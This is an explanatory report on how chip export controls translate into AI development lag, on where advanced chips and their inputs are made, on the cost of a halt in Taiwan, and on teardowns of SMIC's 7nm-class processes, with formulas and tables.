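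Control over chips has limits. A satellite image may show a data centre, but not whether it contains AI chips or what they are computing. People can also rent chips and use them remotely, which is why the American government needed new rules in November 2026. And because a trained model is a file, control over chips can make a powerful model harder to create but does little to stop it from spreading after someone steals its weights or its developer publishes them.

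Sastry and colleagues point to TSMC, ASML and Nvidia as firms that each dominate one step of the supply chain. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese chips were improving quickly on paper, but expected manufacturing and software problems to hold China back for at least the rest of the decade. However, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery from foreign competitors during the industrial revolution, which failed entirely. That example is a good reason to doubt that a technological lead can last for generations, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can last a few years.

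### From fewer chips to months of delay

A simple formula turns a shortage of compute into a delay. Suppose that the compute behind the leader's best models grows g-fold each year, and that the rival always has k times less. The rival reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has grown k-fold, which takes

lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k is 7 and g is 4.2, the lag is 1.95 ÷ 1.44, or 1.36 years, which is about 16 months.

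This leaves out algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with fewer operations. A common estimate is a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If new methods reach both countries at once, effective compute grows 4.2 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year in each, and the lag falls to ln(7) ÷ ln(12.6), or about 9 months. The leader still has seven times as much compute, but the rival reaches each level sooner after the leader does because effective compute is growing faster in both countries.

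Current estimates of g are a little higher. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Across that interval, the nine-month result ranges only from 8.1 to 9.4 months. Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain. Mertens and colleagues estimate a shared gain of 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct comparisons of individual models that range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but warns that this method is unreliable.

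The table applies the formula with fivefold growth in compute. The ratios of 3, 7, 12 and 17 all appear in Rhodium Group's scenarios for the years up to 2030.

| Rival's shortage of compute (k) | Lag on compute alone | With threefold algorithmic gain a year | With tenfold algorithmic gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times less | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 7 times less | 15 months | 9 months | 6 months |
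| 12 times less | 19 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 17 times less | 21 months | 13 months | 9 months |

The lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so each further tightening adds less delay. Raising the ratio from 3 to 12 takes four times as much restriction but only roughly doubles the lag.

Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year, and a given shortage delays a rival longer when the whole field slows down. About a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a sensible limit of nine months around 2027. Without that contribution, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. A sevenfold shortage would then set the rival back 10 months instead of 9, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year. The computing power of newly sold chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, and if training compute slowed to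 that rate, the lag would be about 12 months.

The formula also assumes that compute grows equally fast on both sides. Suppose instead that the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the rival's only threefold, while the assumptions about algorithms stay the same. The rival would then reach the leader's present level in 11 months, but it would reach the leader's level of a year from now 13 months after the leader does. Controls on chipmaking machines work partly by slowing the growth of the rival's compute in this way.

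The weakest assumption is that a country's total compute can stand in for that of its best developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together. A country with fewer chips could make up for some of the shortage by pooling them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had five times as much AI compute as China in 2024. In its scenario for the following years, China puts 10 percent of the world's compute into a single project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. The ratio between the leading projects is then 2 or less, rather than the national ratio of 5, and the formula gives a lag of at most 3 months. The group's own forecast was a lag of 3 to 6 months.

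*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, also argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. It concludes that China could assemble clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but would struggle once a single model requires millions. China could choose to pool its chips, but in mid-2025 it was far from doing so. Blablová and Rahman describe dozens of Chinese developers dividing a limited supply of domestic chips, which would make the compute gap between the two countries' best developers wider than the gap between their national totals.

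The formula also gives a rough check on Anthropic's figure of a 12-to-24-month lead. With fivefold annual growth in compute and a shared threefold annual gain from algorithms, the United States would need 15 times China's compute for a 12-month lead and 225 times for a 24-month lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China, enough for a lead of just under 11 months. If each new algorithm took a year to reach Chinese developers, the lead would grow to between 15 and 16 months. Chips alone are therefore unlikely to produce the upper half of Anthropic's range. The company also wants action against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

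### Efficiency gains and fast followers

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek as proof that clever engineering can replace chips. Chatham House notes that the company released a highly competitive model for much less than its American rivals spent, despite limited computing resources. The standard reply, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model than before, which also benefits the leader, who has a larger budget.

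A leader that learns of DeepSeek's methods can use them on more chips. An efficiency gain that spreads therefore doesn't remove the leader's compute advantage, although it does shorten the follower's lag in months, as the table shows. Pilz and colleagues also describe conditions in which the follower gains more. If performance on a task has a ceiling, the leader gains little from further improvement, and others catch up. If a leading developer publishes its model's weights or spies steal them, a rival gets the model without paying to train it.

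Algorithmic advances may also benefit the leader more than the follower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Some algorithmic advances therefore mainly benefit developers who can train at large scale. But the experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the conclusions about frontier models are extrapolations. A rival with a seventh of the leader's compute is probably close enough in scale to get most of the benefit.

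Followers have another advantage, which the formula leaves out. They can copy what worked, while the pioneer has to discover what is possible and run the experiments that fail. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that reached a modest fixed score on MMLU-Pro, and found that the compute it needed fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year. At that rate, and with compute growing fivefold a year, a sevenfold shortage delays a follower by less than 7 months. Part of the 50-fold drop came from techniques that individual companies kept to themselves, so not every follower could have achieved it.

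Distillation makes it even easier to follow the leading developers. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to the frontier in large part because of distillation, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. If that is right, a small measured lag does not show that compute is unimportant, because Chinese developers have been benefiting from American compute. It also means that restricting chips without restricting access to models leaves a large gap in the controls.

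### Experiments and customers

A rival can match the leader's largest training run by cutting back on everything else. Suppose the leader has seven times as much compute as the rival and uses 10 percent of it to train its best model. The rival can train an equally large model with 70 percent of its own compute, which leaves it 30 percent for experiments and customers. The leader still has 90 percent of its compute for those purposes, or 21 times as much as the rival.

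The two countries' best models could get similar benchmark scores even if the rival, short of computing power, serves far fewer users, charges more or runs its model for less time on each question. Inference, which means running a trained model, accounts for most AI computing in ordinary use. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of 80 to 90 percent from Nvidia and Amazon. Benchmark scores could therefore understate the effect of a control on computing power.

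Research also takes compute, since researchers have to test their ideas in training runs. Anthropic argues that better algorithms get more out of compute but can't replace it, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements. The AI Futures Project makes the same point, noting that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. The group also estimates that progress would speed up only 25-fold if AI systems as good as the best human researcher expanded a company's research staff a thousandfold, because the extra researchers would be competing for the same chips. On that estimate, even a workforce several times more talented than America's would not make up for a severe shortage of compute.

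### Whether a lead of months would matter

In most technologies, a nine-month lead would be little more than a commercial advantage. People who expect AI to automate AI research think AI is different because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes this has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors.

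If automating AI research made progress five times faster in the leading country, a six-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The rival would also need chips to run its own automated researchers, and with a seventh of the compute it could run only a seventh as many. The leader could therefore use its advantage in chips to develop better algorithms and widen a modest lead.

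How much a shortage of computing power slows a rival depends largely on whether the leader can keep its discoveries secret. If automated research improved algorithms a hundredfold each year and every improvement spread at once, the lag from a sevenfold shortage would shrink to less than 4 months. The AI Futures Project thinks that algorithmic secrets leak easily, because companies hire each other's staff and learn from each other's published papers and products. Tighter security would slow the leaks, but the group expects it to slow research as well.

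Other supporters want the lead so that American developers have time to be careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while keeping the export controls on China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time such a lead could provide. Its example assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, taking both figures from an AI Futures Project scenario. These assumptions imply that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, a source that runs out as the gap closes. The example shows why a follower that depends heavily on the leader could take longer to catch up than the size of the gap suggests.

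Rhodium Group reports that Jensen Huang and other doubters in the industry regard recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal course of development, and expect tighter controls to speed up Chinese self-reliance. Chatham House thinks the contest depends at least as much on how quickly businesses and public services adopt AI, which does not always require the largest model. If there is a limit to how much better AI can help with the useful tasks, as with the engineer who checks the code every few hours, a rival nine months behind may lose very little.

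Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model is not enough for military dominance, which also takes factories, energy, engineers and allies. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

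The value of a delay also depends on its timing. The AI Futures Project expected the critical period to be 2027 and 2028, when China would still be struggling to make its own advanced chips. It conceded that if rapid AI self-improvement did not arrive until the 2030s, China would be in a strong position.

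## Industry statistics on where advanced chips are made

Industry statistics support the premise that advanced chips come from a few firms in countries that the United States can influence. Which country appears strongest depends on whether the statistics measure factories or sales. AI chips depend on American designers and TSMC, but also on South Korea for most of their memory, and on the Netherlands and Japan for machines and materials that chipmakers can't easily get elsewhere.

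### The narrow points in the supply chain

Market researchers publish shares of the foundry and memory markets every quarter. The latest are in TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Figures for equipment, materials and software appear less often, and most of those below come from two reports by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for the American chip industry. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan et al., 2021) relies mainly on 2019 data, and *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) updates many of the figures to 2022. *Beyond Chips*, by the think tank American Action Forum, cites newer SIA figures for equipment.

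| Step | Leading suppliers | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry services, all nodes | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TrendForce |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| EUV machines | ASML, practically 100% | Market share, published 2021 | Varas and colleagues |
| Light-sensitive coating (photoresist) | Japanese companies, 90% | Supply, published 2021 | Varas and colleagues |
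| Machines that apply and develop it | Japanese companies, over 90% | Market share, published 2021 | Varas and colleagues |
| Chip design software | Three US-based companies, 85% together | Market share, published 2021 | Varas and colleagues |
| All chipmaking equipment | United States 41%, Europe 24%, Japan 24% | Value added, 2024 | American Action Forum |
| Packaging and testing, all kinds | Mainland China 30%, Taiwan 28% | Capacity, 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |

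SMIC ranks third among foundries because the ranking includes chips made on older nodes. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) found that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10nm at commercial scale. Two other large foundries, UMC and GlobalFoundries, had decided not to compete at that level. SMIC has since made 7nm chips without EUV lithography. TSMC's share of AI chips is well above its 72.5 percent share of foundry revenue because its rivals make few of them.

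SK Hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market fell from 64 to 50 percent in a year, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 percent. Both companies are South Korean, and their combined share changed little, from 79 to 83 percent. Micron is American, but it makes most of its memory chips in Taiwan and Japan.

Advanced packaging is harder to quantify because packaging capacity figures mostly cover cheaper methods, which companies use wherever labour is inexpensive. AI chips need TSMC's CoWoS or a similar method, and most CoWoS lines are in Taiwan. In *Foundry 2.0*, a forecast from the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month.

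Five companies dominate chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML's American subsidiary, Cymer, supplies the light source for its EUV machines, and about 27 percent of the 5,000 suppliers for those machines are in North America. This dependence helps explain why American officials had influence over the Dutch company's sales to China.

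Other countries have similar leverage. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime compensation, Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea bought about $400 million worth of them from Japan each year, but Varas and colleagues estimate that $80 billion of its annual chip exports depended on them. Japan later approved export licences and the dispute cooled.

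### How the answer changes with the measure

| Measure | Taiwan | United States | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for logic chips below 10nm, by location of the fab, 2022 | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Capacity for all chips, by location of the fab, 2022 | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Foundry revenue, by location of the owner, second quarter of 2026 | 78% | 3% | 8.5% |
| Value added in the whole supply chain, 2022 | 11–12% | 38% | 11–12% |

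The first, second and fourth rows come from Varadarajan and colleagues. The third adds up the figures for the companies in TrendForce's top ten, so it leaves out small foundries. The third row also explains why *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on a Taiwanese government website, puts Taiwan's share of the global foundry market at over 78 percent. That figure is a share of revenue by owner, so it includes what TSMC earns from its fabs in Japan, mainland China and Arizona.

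A wafer of 3nm AI processors sells for many times the price of a wafer of older chips for cars, but both count equally toward capacity, so revenue and capacity can move in opposite directions. TSMC's share of foundry revenue was 53.1 percent in the third quarter of 2021 (Jeong, *The 3Q Foundry Market Grew by 12%*) and 71 percent four years later (TrendForce, 2025). Over a similar period, China was adding capacity for older chips. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* finds that mainland China's share of foundry capacity is growing while the shares of Taiwan, Japan, Europe and the United States shrink. China leads by number of wafers, but Taiwan leads by their value, which matters more for AI.

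Market share also depends on how the market is defined. TrendForce counts only work done for other companies, so it leaves out the processors that Intel makes for itself. Zeng uses a wider definition that includes companies like Intel, and expects TSMC to have 44 percent of the market in 2026.

The American share is highest when chips are counted by the company that owns the product. SIA (2025) credits American companies with half of global chip sales, which totaled $630.5 billion in 2024. The American share is larger for AI. American Action Forum cites a Stanford University estimate that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. All three companies rely on fabs owned by others to make these chips.

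### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

People often say that Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. The number comes from Varas and colleagues, who counted fab capacity for logic chips below 10nm in 2019 and found 92 percent of it in Taiwan and 8 percent in South Korea. Only 2 percent of the world's wafer capacity was that advanced, so one new production line could have changed the shares noticeably. SIA (2021) repeated the figure in a leaflet as current, without saying it was from 2019.

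The two organisations' next count, for 2022, put Taiwan at 69 percent, South Korea at 31 percent and the United States at zero. The US figure was zero partly because the category covers only processes named below 10nm. This excluded Intel's 10nm process, which was already running in American fabs and packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7nm.

Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that by 2032 Taiwan's share will fall to 47 percent and the United States' share will rise to 28 percent. If Taiwan's share fell steadily from 2022 to 2032, it would be about 60 percent in 2026. The figure may well be higher, because TSMC has expanded in Taiwan to meet demand for AI chips and Intel has cancelled a large German fab that the forecast included. For AI chips alone, "about 90 percent" is still a reasonable figure for Taiwan's share, although the 2019 count did not measure that share.

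### Why production concentrated

An advanced logic fab costs about $20 billion to build and equip, according to Varas and colleagues, compared with $13 billion for an aircraft carrier. If the owner writes off the $20 billion over five years and the fab processes 30,000 wafers a month at full capacity, each wafer has to bring in about $11,000 just to cover the building and its machines. At half capacity, each has to bring in about $22,000. A company therefore needs to be confident of very large orders before it builds, which is easiest for the company that already has the most customers.

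A foundry with many orders also usually improves its yield faster, because engineers find the faults in a new process by running wafers through it. Suppose two foundries each spend $18,000 on a wafer that holds 60 large dies. The first has a yield of 80 percent and gets 48 working dies at $375 each, while the second has a yield of 50 percent and gets 30 at $600 each. Customers choose the first foundry, so its engineers get more wafers to learn from.

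TSMC's business model helped it win those orders. It sells no chips of its own design, so Apple and AMD can give it their plans without helping a competitor. Samsung, by contrast, competes with Apple in phones, and Intel with AMD in processors. TSMC also gained potential customers as more chip companies gave up manufacturing. Companies without fabs had less than 10 percent of global chip sales in 2000 and almost 30 percent in 2019. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* puts their share at 47 percent in 2025.

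Government support mattered too. Taiwan chose semiconductors as a priority industry in 1974, and later offered tax credits that could cover up to 35 percent of a fab's capital expenses. In 2021, Taiwanese incentives were worth 25 to 30 percent of what a new fab cost to build and run for ten years, compared with 10 to 15 percent in the United States and Europe. Varas and colleagues estimated that an advanced logic fab in Taiwan or South Korea cost 22 percent less over ten years than one in the United States. They attributed 40 to 70 percent of the American cost disadvantage to incentives, depending on the kind of fab. SIA was campaigning for subsidies when it published these estimates, so it had a reason to emphasise the part of the cost gap that subsidies could close.

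### American subsidies and factories

The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, provided $52 billion, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research. It also gave companies a tax credit worth 25 percent of their investment in chip factories, and Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in 2025. Varadarajan and colleagues counted 80 new semiconductor manufacturing projects announced in the United States between 2020 and the end of 2023. They expected the country to attract 28 percent of global investment in chip factories from 2024 to 2032, compared with 9 percent without the Act.

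That investment would triple American wafer capacity but raise the country's share of the world total only from 10 to 14 percent, because every other major region is also building. Making all the chips it uses would cost the United States far more. Varas and colleagues estimate more than $1 trillion over ten years, including over $400 billion in government incentives.

TSMC received an award of up to $6.6 billion for its site in Phoenix, Arizona. The first fab there began volume production of 4nm chips in late 2024. These chips belong to TSMC's 5nm family, which the company had started making in Taiwan about four years earlier. TSMC originally planned the fab for 20,000 wafers a month, while Zeng gives the company's target for 3nm alone as 165,000 a month. The second Arizona fab is due to make 3nm chips from 2027. *Taiwan and the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2023) dates the start of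 3nm production in Taiwan to 2022, five years earlier. TSMC's 2nm chips, made in Taiwan, brought in their first revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona in October 2025. But the dies from these wafers still have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging before anyone can use them. Amkor is building a packaging plant near Phoenix that it expects to open in 2028, and TSMC also plans one in Arizona.

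Intel has done more to bring the newest technology to the United States. Its 18A process, of the same generation as TSMC's 2nm, runs in a new fab in Chandler, Arizona, so the country now has some leading-edge fabrication. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had chips of this generation on sale in the first quarter of 2026, while the first device with a TSMC 2nm chip was not due until the third.

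A chipmaker can make its own processors more easily than it can win customers from TSMC. Intel has used its 18A process mainly for its own products, and the first of them, the Panther Lake laptop processor, also contains dies made by TSMC. In late 2025, Lapedus described the yields of both Intel and Samsung as questionable in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*. The American government has a direct interest in Intel's success because it took a stake of about 10 percent in the company in August 2025, paid for largely with CHIPS Act grants that it had not yet handed over.

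SemiMedia, a trade news site, cites a TrendForce forecast that the United States will have about 28 percent of advanced capacity by 2030, two years earlier than in the SIA forecast. The two forecasts are hard to compare because TrendForce has usually counted everything at 16nm and below as advanced. Under both, most leading-edge capacity will still be outside the United States.

### What a halt in Taiwan would cost

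Varas and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of the damage if every foundry in Taiwan stopped for a year. The foundries would lose a year's revenue, which was $42 billion at the time. Based on the share of phones, computers, servers, car electronics and industrial cameras that relied on Taiwanese chips, they estimated that device makers would lose $490 billion in sales. If the halt were permanent, replacing the capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

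The ratio is nearly 12 to 1 because a phone maker can't sell a phone that lacks one inexpensive part. The estimate covers only device makers and leaves out the losses of companies that need new computers or cars, but in a real halt companies would also use up their stocks and find some substitutes. A smaller disruption occurred in September 1999, when an earthquake cut power to Taiwan's main chip district for six days and memory prices tripled.

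The sums are also out of date. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC alone earned $40.2 billion, almost as much as all Taiwanese foundries earned in the year that Varas and colleagues used. At the old ratio of device makers' losses to foundry revenue, a year without TSMC would now cost device makers about $1.9 trillion. That is probably too high, because much of TSMC's growth comes from AI processors. These make up a large part of a server's price, so a missing $30,000 processor holds up less additional value, relative to its price, than a missing $30 chip.

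Other estimates use broader methods. Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that companies could lose up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue if a blockade cut off Taiwan's chips, and put the total economic activity at risk above $2 trillion. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in the first year, or 10 percent of world output, including the effects of lost trade, sanctions and financial panic as well as the chip shortage. The Bloomberg figure is useful for assessing a war, but it would greatly overstate the cost of an earthquake or a power failure that stopped only the fabs.

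### Whether chips protect Taiwan

Some Taiwanese politicians and foreign analysts call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that the Chinese and American electronics industries both need Taiwanese chips, so China would hesitate to attack and the United States has a strong reason to help defend the island. China would also gain little by capturing the fabs, which need spare parts, software and engineers from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to keep running. People who hold this view worry that moving production to Arizona will weaken the shield. TSMC has so far kept its newest processes in Taiwan.

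Sceptics reply that a Chinese government would decide on war mainly for political reasons, and might accept a huge economic loss. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that close trade ties do not always prevent a war. The shield could also become an incentive for a blockade if Chinese leaders thought it would hurt the United States more than China. Export controls make that more plausible because they reduce what China gets from TSMC's best fabs, so China would lose less if those fabs stopped. Nobody can measure deterrence from the outside, and the absence of a war so far fits both views.

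The United States is more exposed in AI than in most other industries. It can keep TSMC from serving Huawei because TSMC needs American machines, but that leverage doesn't protect the American chip supply from a blockade or an earthquake. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, American AI developers would lose almost all their new processors within months, and South Korean HBM would pile up without processors to attach it to. Chinese developers would also lose chips, but those who buy processors from SMIC could keep buying them as long as SMIC's machines and materials lasted.

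A long halt could therefore undo part of what the controls are meant to achieve. Suppose the United States starts with seven times China's computing power and adds nothing for a year, while China doubles its own from domestic supply. The ratio would fall to 3.5, and American buyers could not quickly restore it. TSMC's Arizona fab would not help much in the meantime, because its AI wafers must be packaged before use, and the packaging lines are in Taiwan.

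## Teardowns and factory data on what Chinese plants can make

SMIC would be China's main source of AI processors if foreign supplies stopped, but it publishes little about its most advanced processes and does not disclose their yields. Most of what outsiders know comes from teardowns, in which a laboratory buys a finished product, usually a Huawei phone, and takes the chip apart.

### What a teardown measures

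The laboratory photographs the bare die to see how much area the designer gave to each part. Then it cuts thin slices through the transistors and wiring and examines them with an electron microscope. It mainly measures pitch, the distance from one line of a repeating pattern to the next. The gates, the fins and every layer of wiring all have their own pitches.

Comparing manufacturing processes by a single pitch can be misleading. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, found that the finest wiring in a recent SMIC chip has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 in Intel's Panther Lake processor. Intel's process is still far ahead. It delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front, so Intel doesn't need to pack the wires there as tightly.

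Transistor density is a better basis for comparison. The usual formula averages two common building blocks, a simple logic gate and a flip-flop, which stores one bit:

density = 0.6 × density of the logic gate + 0.4 × density of the flip-flop

The result describes tightly packed logic, and the average density of a whole chip is lower. It is also approximate, because Ahmad and Wagner measured features a few nanometres wide in a handful of slices. They could infer from the pattern of the lines how many times SMIC had divided each line, but not what wavelength of light it had used.

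A teardown can't reveal yield, volume or cost. The laboratory buys its chip in a shop, so it sees only a die that worked and can't tell whether SMIC threw away one die or nine for each good one.

### Three generations of 7nm

SMIC calls its 7nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* reports that TechInsights examined N+1 and classed it as 7nm, though with looser pitches than rival 7nm processes. The policy analyst Gregory Allen, quoted by the research centre ICLE, writes that SMIC was selling 7nm chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. N+2 followed in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes N+2 as reportedly a close copy of N7, TSMC's original 7nm process.

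In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the third generation in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. Ahmad and Wagner published a more detailed teardown in June 2026. For comparison, they took apart a cheap phone chip made with TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process.

| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
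| Height of a standard logic cell | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
| Pitch of the finest wiring | 40nm | 32.5nm | 40nm |
| Million transistors per square millimetre | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The N+2 density is a rough figure calculated from the size of its cells. SMIC's N+3 is about 5 percent denser than TSMC's N6, although TSMC uses EUV machines for N6 and SMIC has none. SMIC saved space by printing finer wires and by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the transistor instead of beside it.

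TSMC's 5nm process fits about a fifth more transistors into the same area than N+3 does. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also finds that N+3 is well behind the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SemiAnalysis, which published Ahmad and Wagner's work, competes with TechInsights for teardown customers, so their agreement makes the result more reliable.

The gap in efficiency is much wider. Huawei's fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts. Apple's current low-power core is 20 percent faster at whole-number calculations and draws 1 watt, so it does 5.4 times as much work per watt. Apple's advantage comes partly from better design and partly from TSMC's newer nodes. Comparing the Kirin with Apple's M1 from 2020, which TSMC made at 5nm, removes most of the difference in nodes. The M1's main core is still 57 percent faster than Huawei's at about the same power.

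### How many years behind

| Measure | China | TSMC or its customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7nm chips | 2021 or 2022 | 2018 | 3–4 years |
| Density of N6 | Late 2025 | Late 2020 | About 5 years |
| Density of TSMC's 5nm process | Not reached by autumn 2026 | 2020 | More than 6 years |
| Core speed at 4.5 watts, against Apple's M1 | Not reached by late 2025 | 2020 | More than 5 years |
| Graphics speed, against Apple's A16 | Late 2025 | 2022 | About 3 years |

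SMIC is five or six years behind by measures of its manufacturing process, and Chris Miller gave the same estimate in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025). The gap in graphics is smaller because a designer can compensate for slow cores by adding more of them. The Kirin 9030 has six graphics units, up from four in its predecessor. Huawei can do the same with AI processors, which also do many calculations in parallel, but this takes more silicon and electricity.

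Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, stacks two dies. Huawei calls the technique LogicFolding and says it raised density by 55 percent on the same node and cut the AI unit's power use by 66 percent, according to Li (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the first photographs of the dies. The dies are the same size, one for logic and one for memory. A social media user who studied the images thinks SMIC used its N+3 process for the logic die and N+2 for the memory die.

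Huawei's density figure is the number of transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint. It rose from 155 million to 238 million, but the new chip has two layers of silicon, so each layer averages only 119 million. SMIC's process did not become denser. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that an AI chip due from AMD in 2026 would reach 460 million counted the same way, while Huawei is aiming for 295 million in 2031. Stacking can still shorten wires and save power, so the product may improve even if the process does not. The research firm Bernstein, cited by IT之家, estimates that the new chip trails Apple's by about three years, compared with four for the previous one.

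### How DUV replaces EUV

A DUV machine that prints 38-nanometre lines with 38-nanometre gaps between them produces a pitch of 76 nanometres. The finest wiring in N+3 has a pitch less than half as wide. SMIC gets there with self-aligned patterning, which uses thin films to multiply the lines that the machine has printed:

1. The fab prints a set of widely spaced lines with one DUV exposure and etches them into a temporary layer.
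2. It coats everything with an even film, which also covers the sides of each line.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides.
4. It dissolves the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, at half the original pitch.
5. For quadruple patterning, it repeats the coating and etching around these walls, which halves the pitch again.
6. It uses further masks to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a break, then etches the pattern into the chip.

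SMIC apparently prints lines at a pitch of 128 nanometres and halves it twice, to 64 and then 32, a sequence Ahmad and Wagner reconstructed from the spacing of the transistor fins. Two of the wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need only one halving, but the finest layer needs two. An EUV machine that prints 13-nanometre features could in principle produce a 32.5-nanometre pitch in one exposure.

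Each division adds rounds of deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, and each cut adds a mask that the machine must align with the existing pattern. The wafer occupies expensive equipment for longer, so a fab needs more machines for the same output. Small errors also accumulate. If the film is slightly too thick, the gaps between lines become uneven. In N+3's finest layer, the measured line widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nanometres. If each extra step ruined one die in a thousand, 100 extra steps would ruin nearly 10 percent of the dies.

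Ahmad and Wagner think that SMIC's future N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's 5nm process without EUV, but that at least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning. An N+5 could go further by moving power lines to the back of the wafer, but it would cost too much to compete with the leading foundries. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by the lithography specialist Chen, examines a SMIC patent application that seems intended to give chip designers more freedom at looser pitches rather than to increase density.

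### Yield and the cost of a working die

Large AI processors suffer most from defects. A common approximation assumes that fatal defects are scattered evenly at random:

yield ≈ exp(−area × defect density)

A die of 6 square centimetres, somewhat smaller than an H100's, has an average of 0.6 fatal defects if there are 0.1 per square centimetre, so the yield is exp(−0.6), or 55 percent. With 0.3 fatal defects per square centimetre, the average is 1.8 and the yield is 17 percent. About 90 such dies fit on a wafer. If processing the wafer costs $10,000, each working die costs about $200 at the lower defect density and $670 at the higher one.

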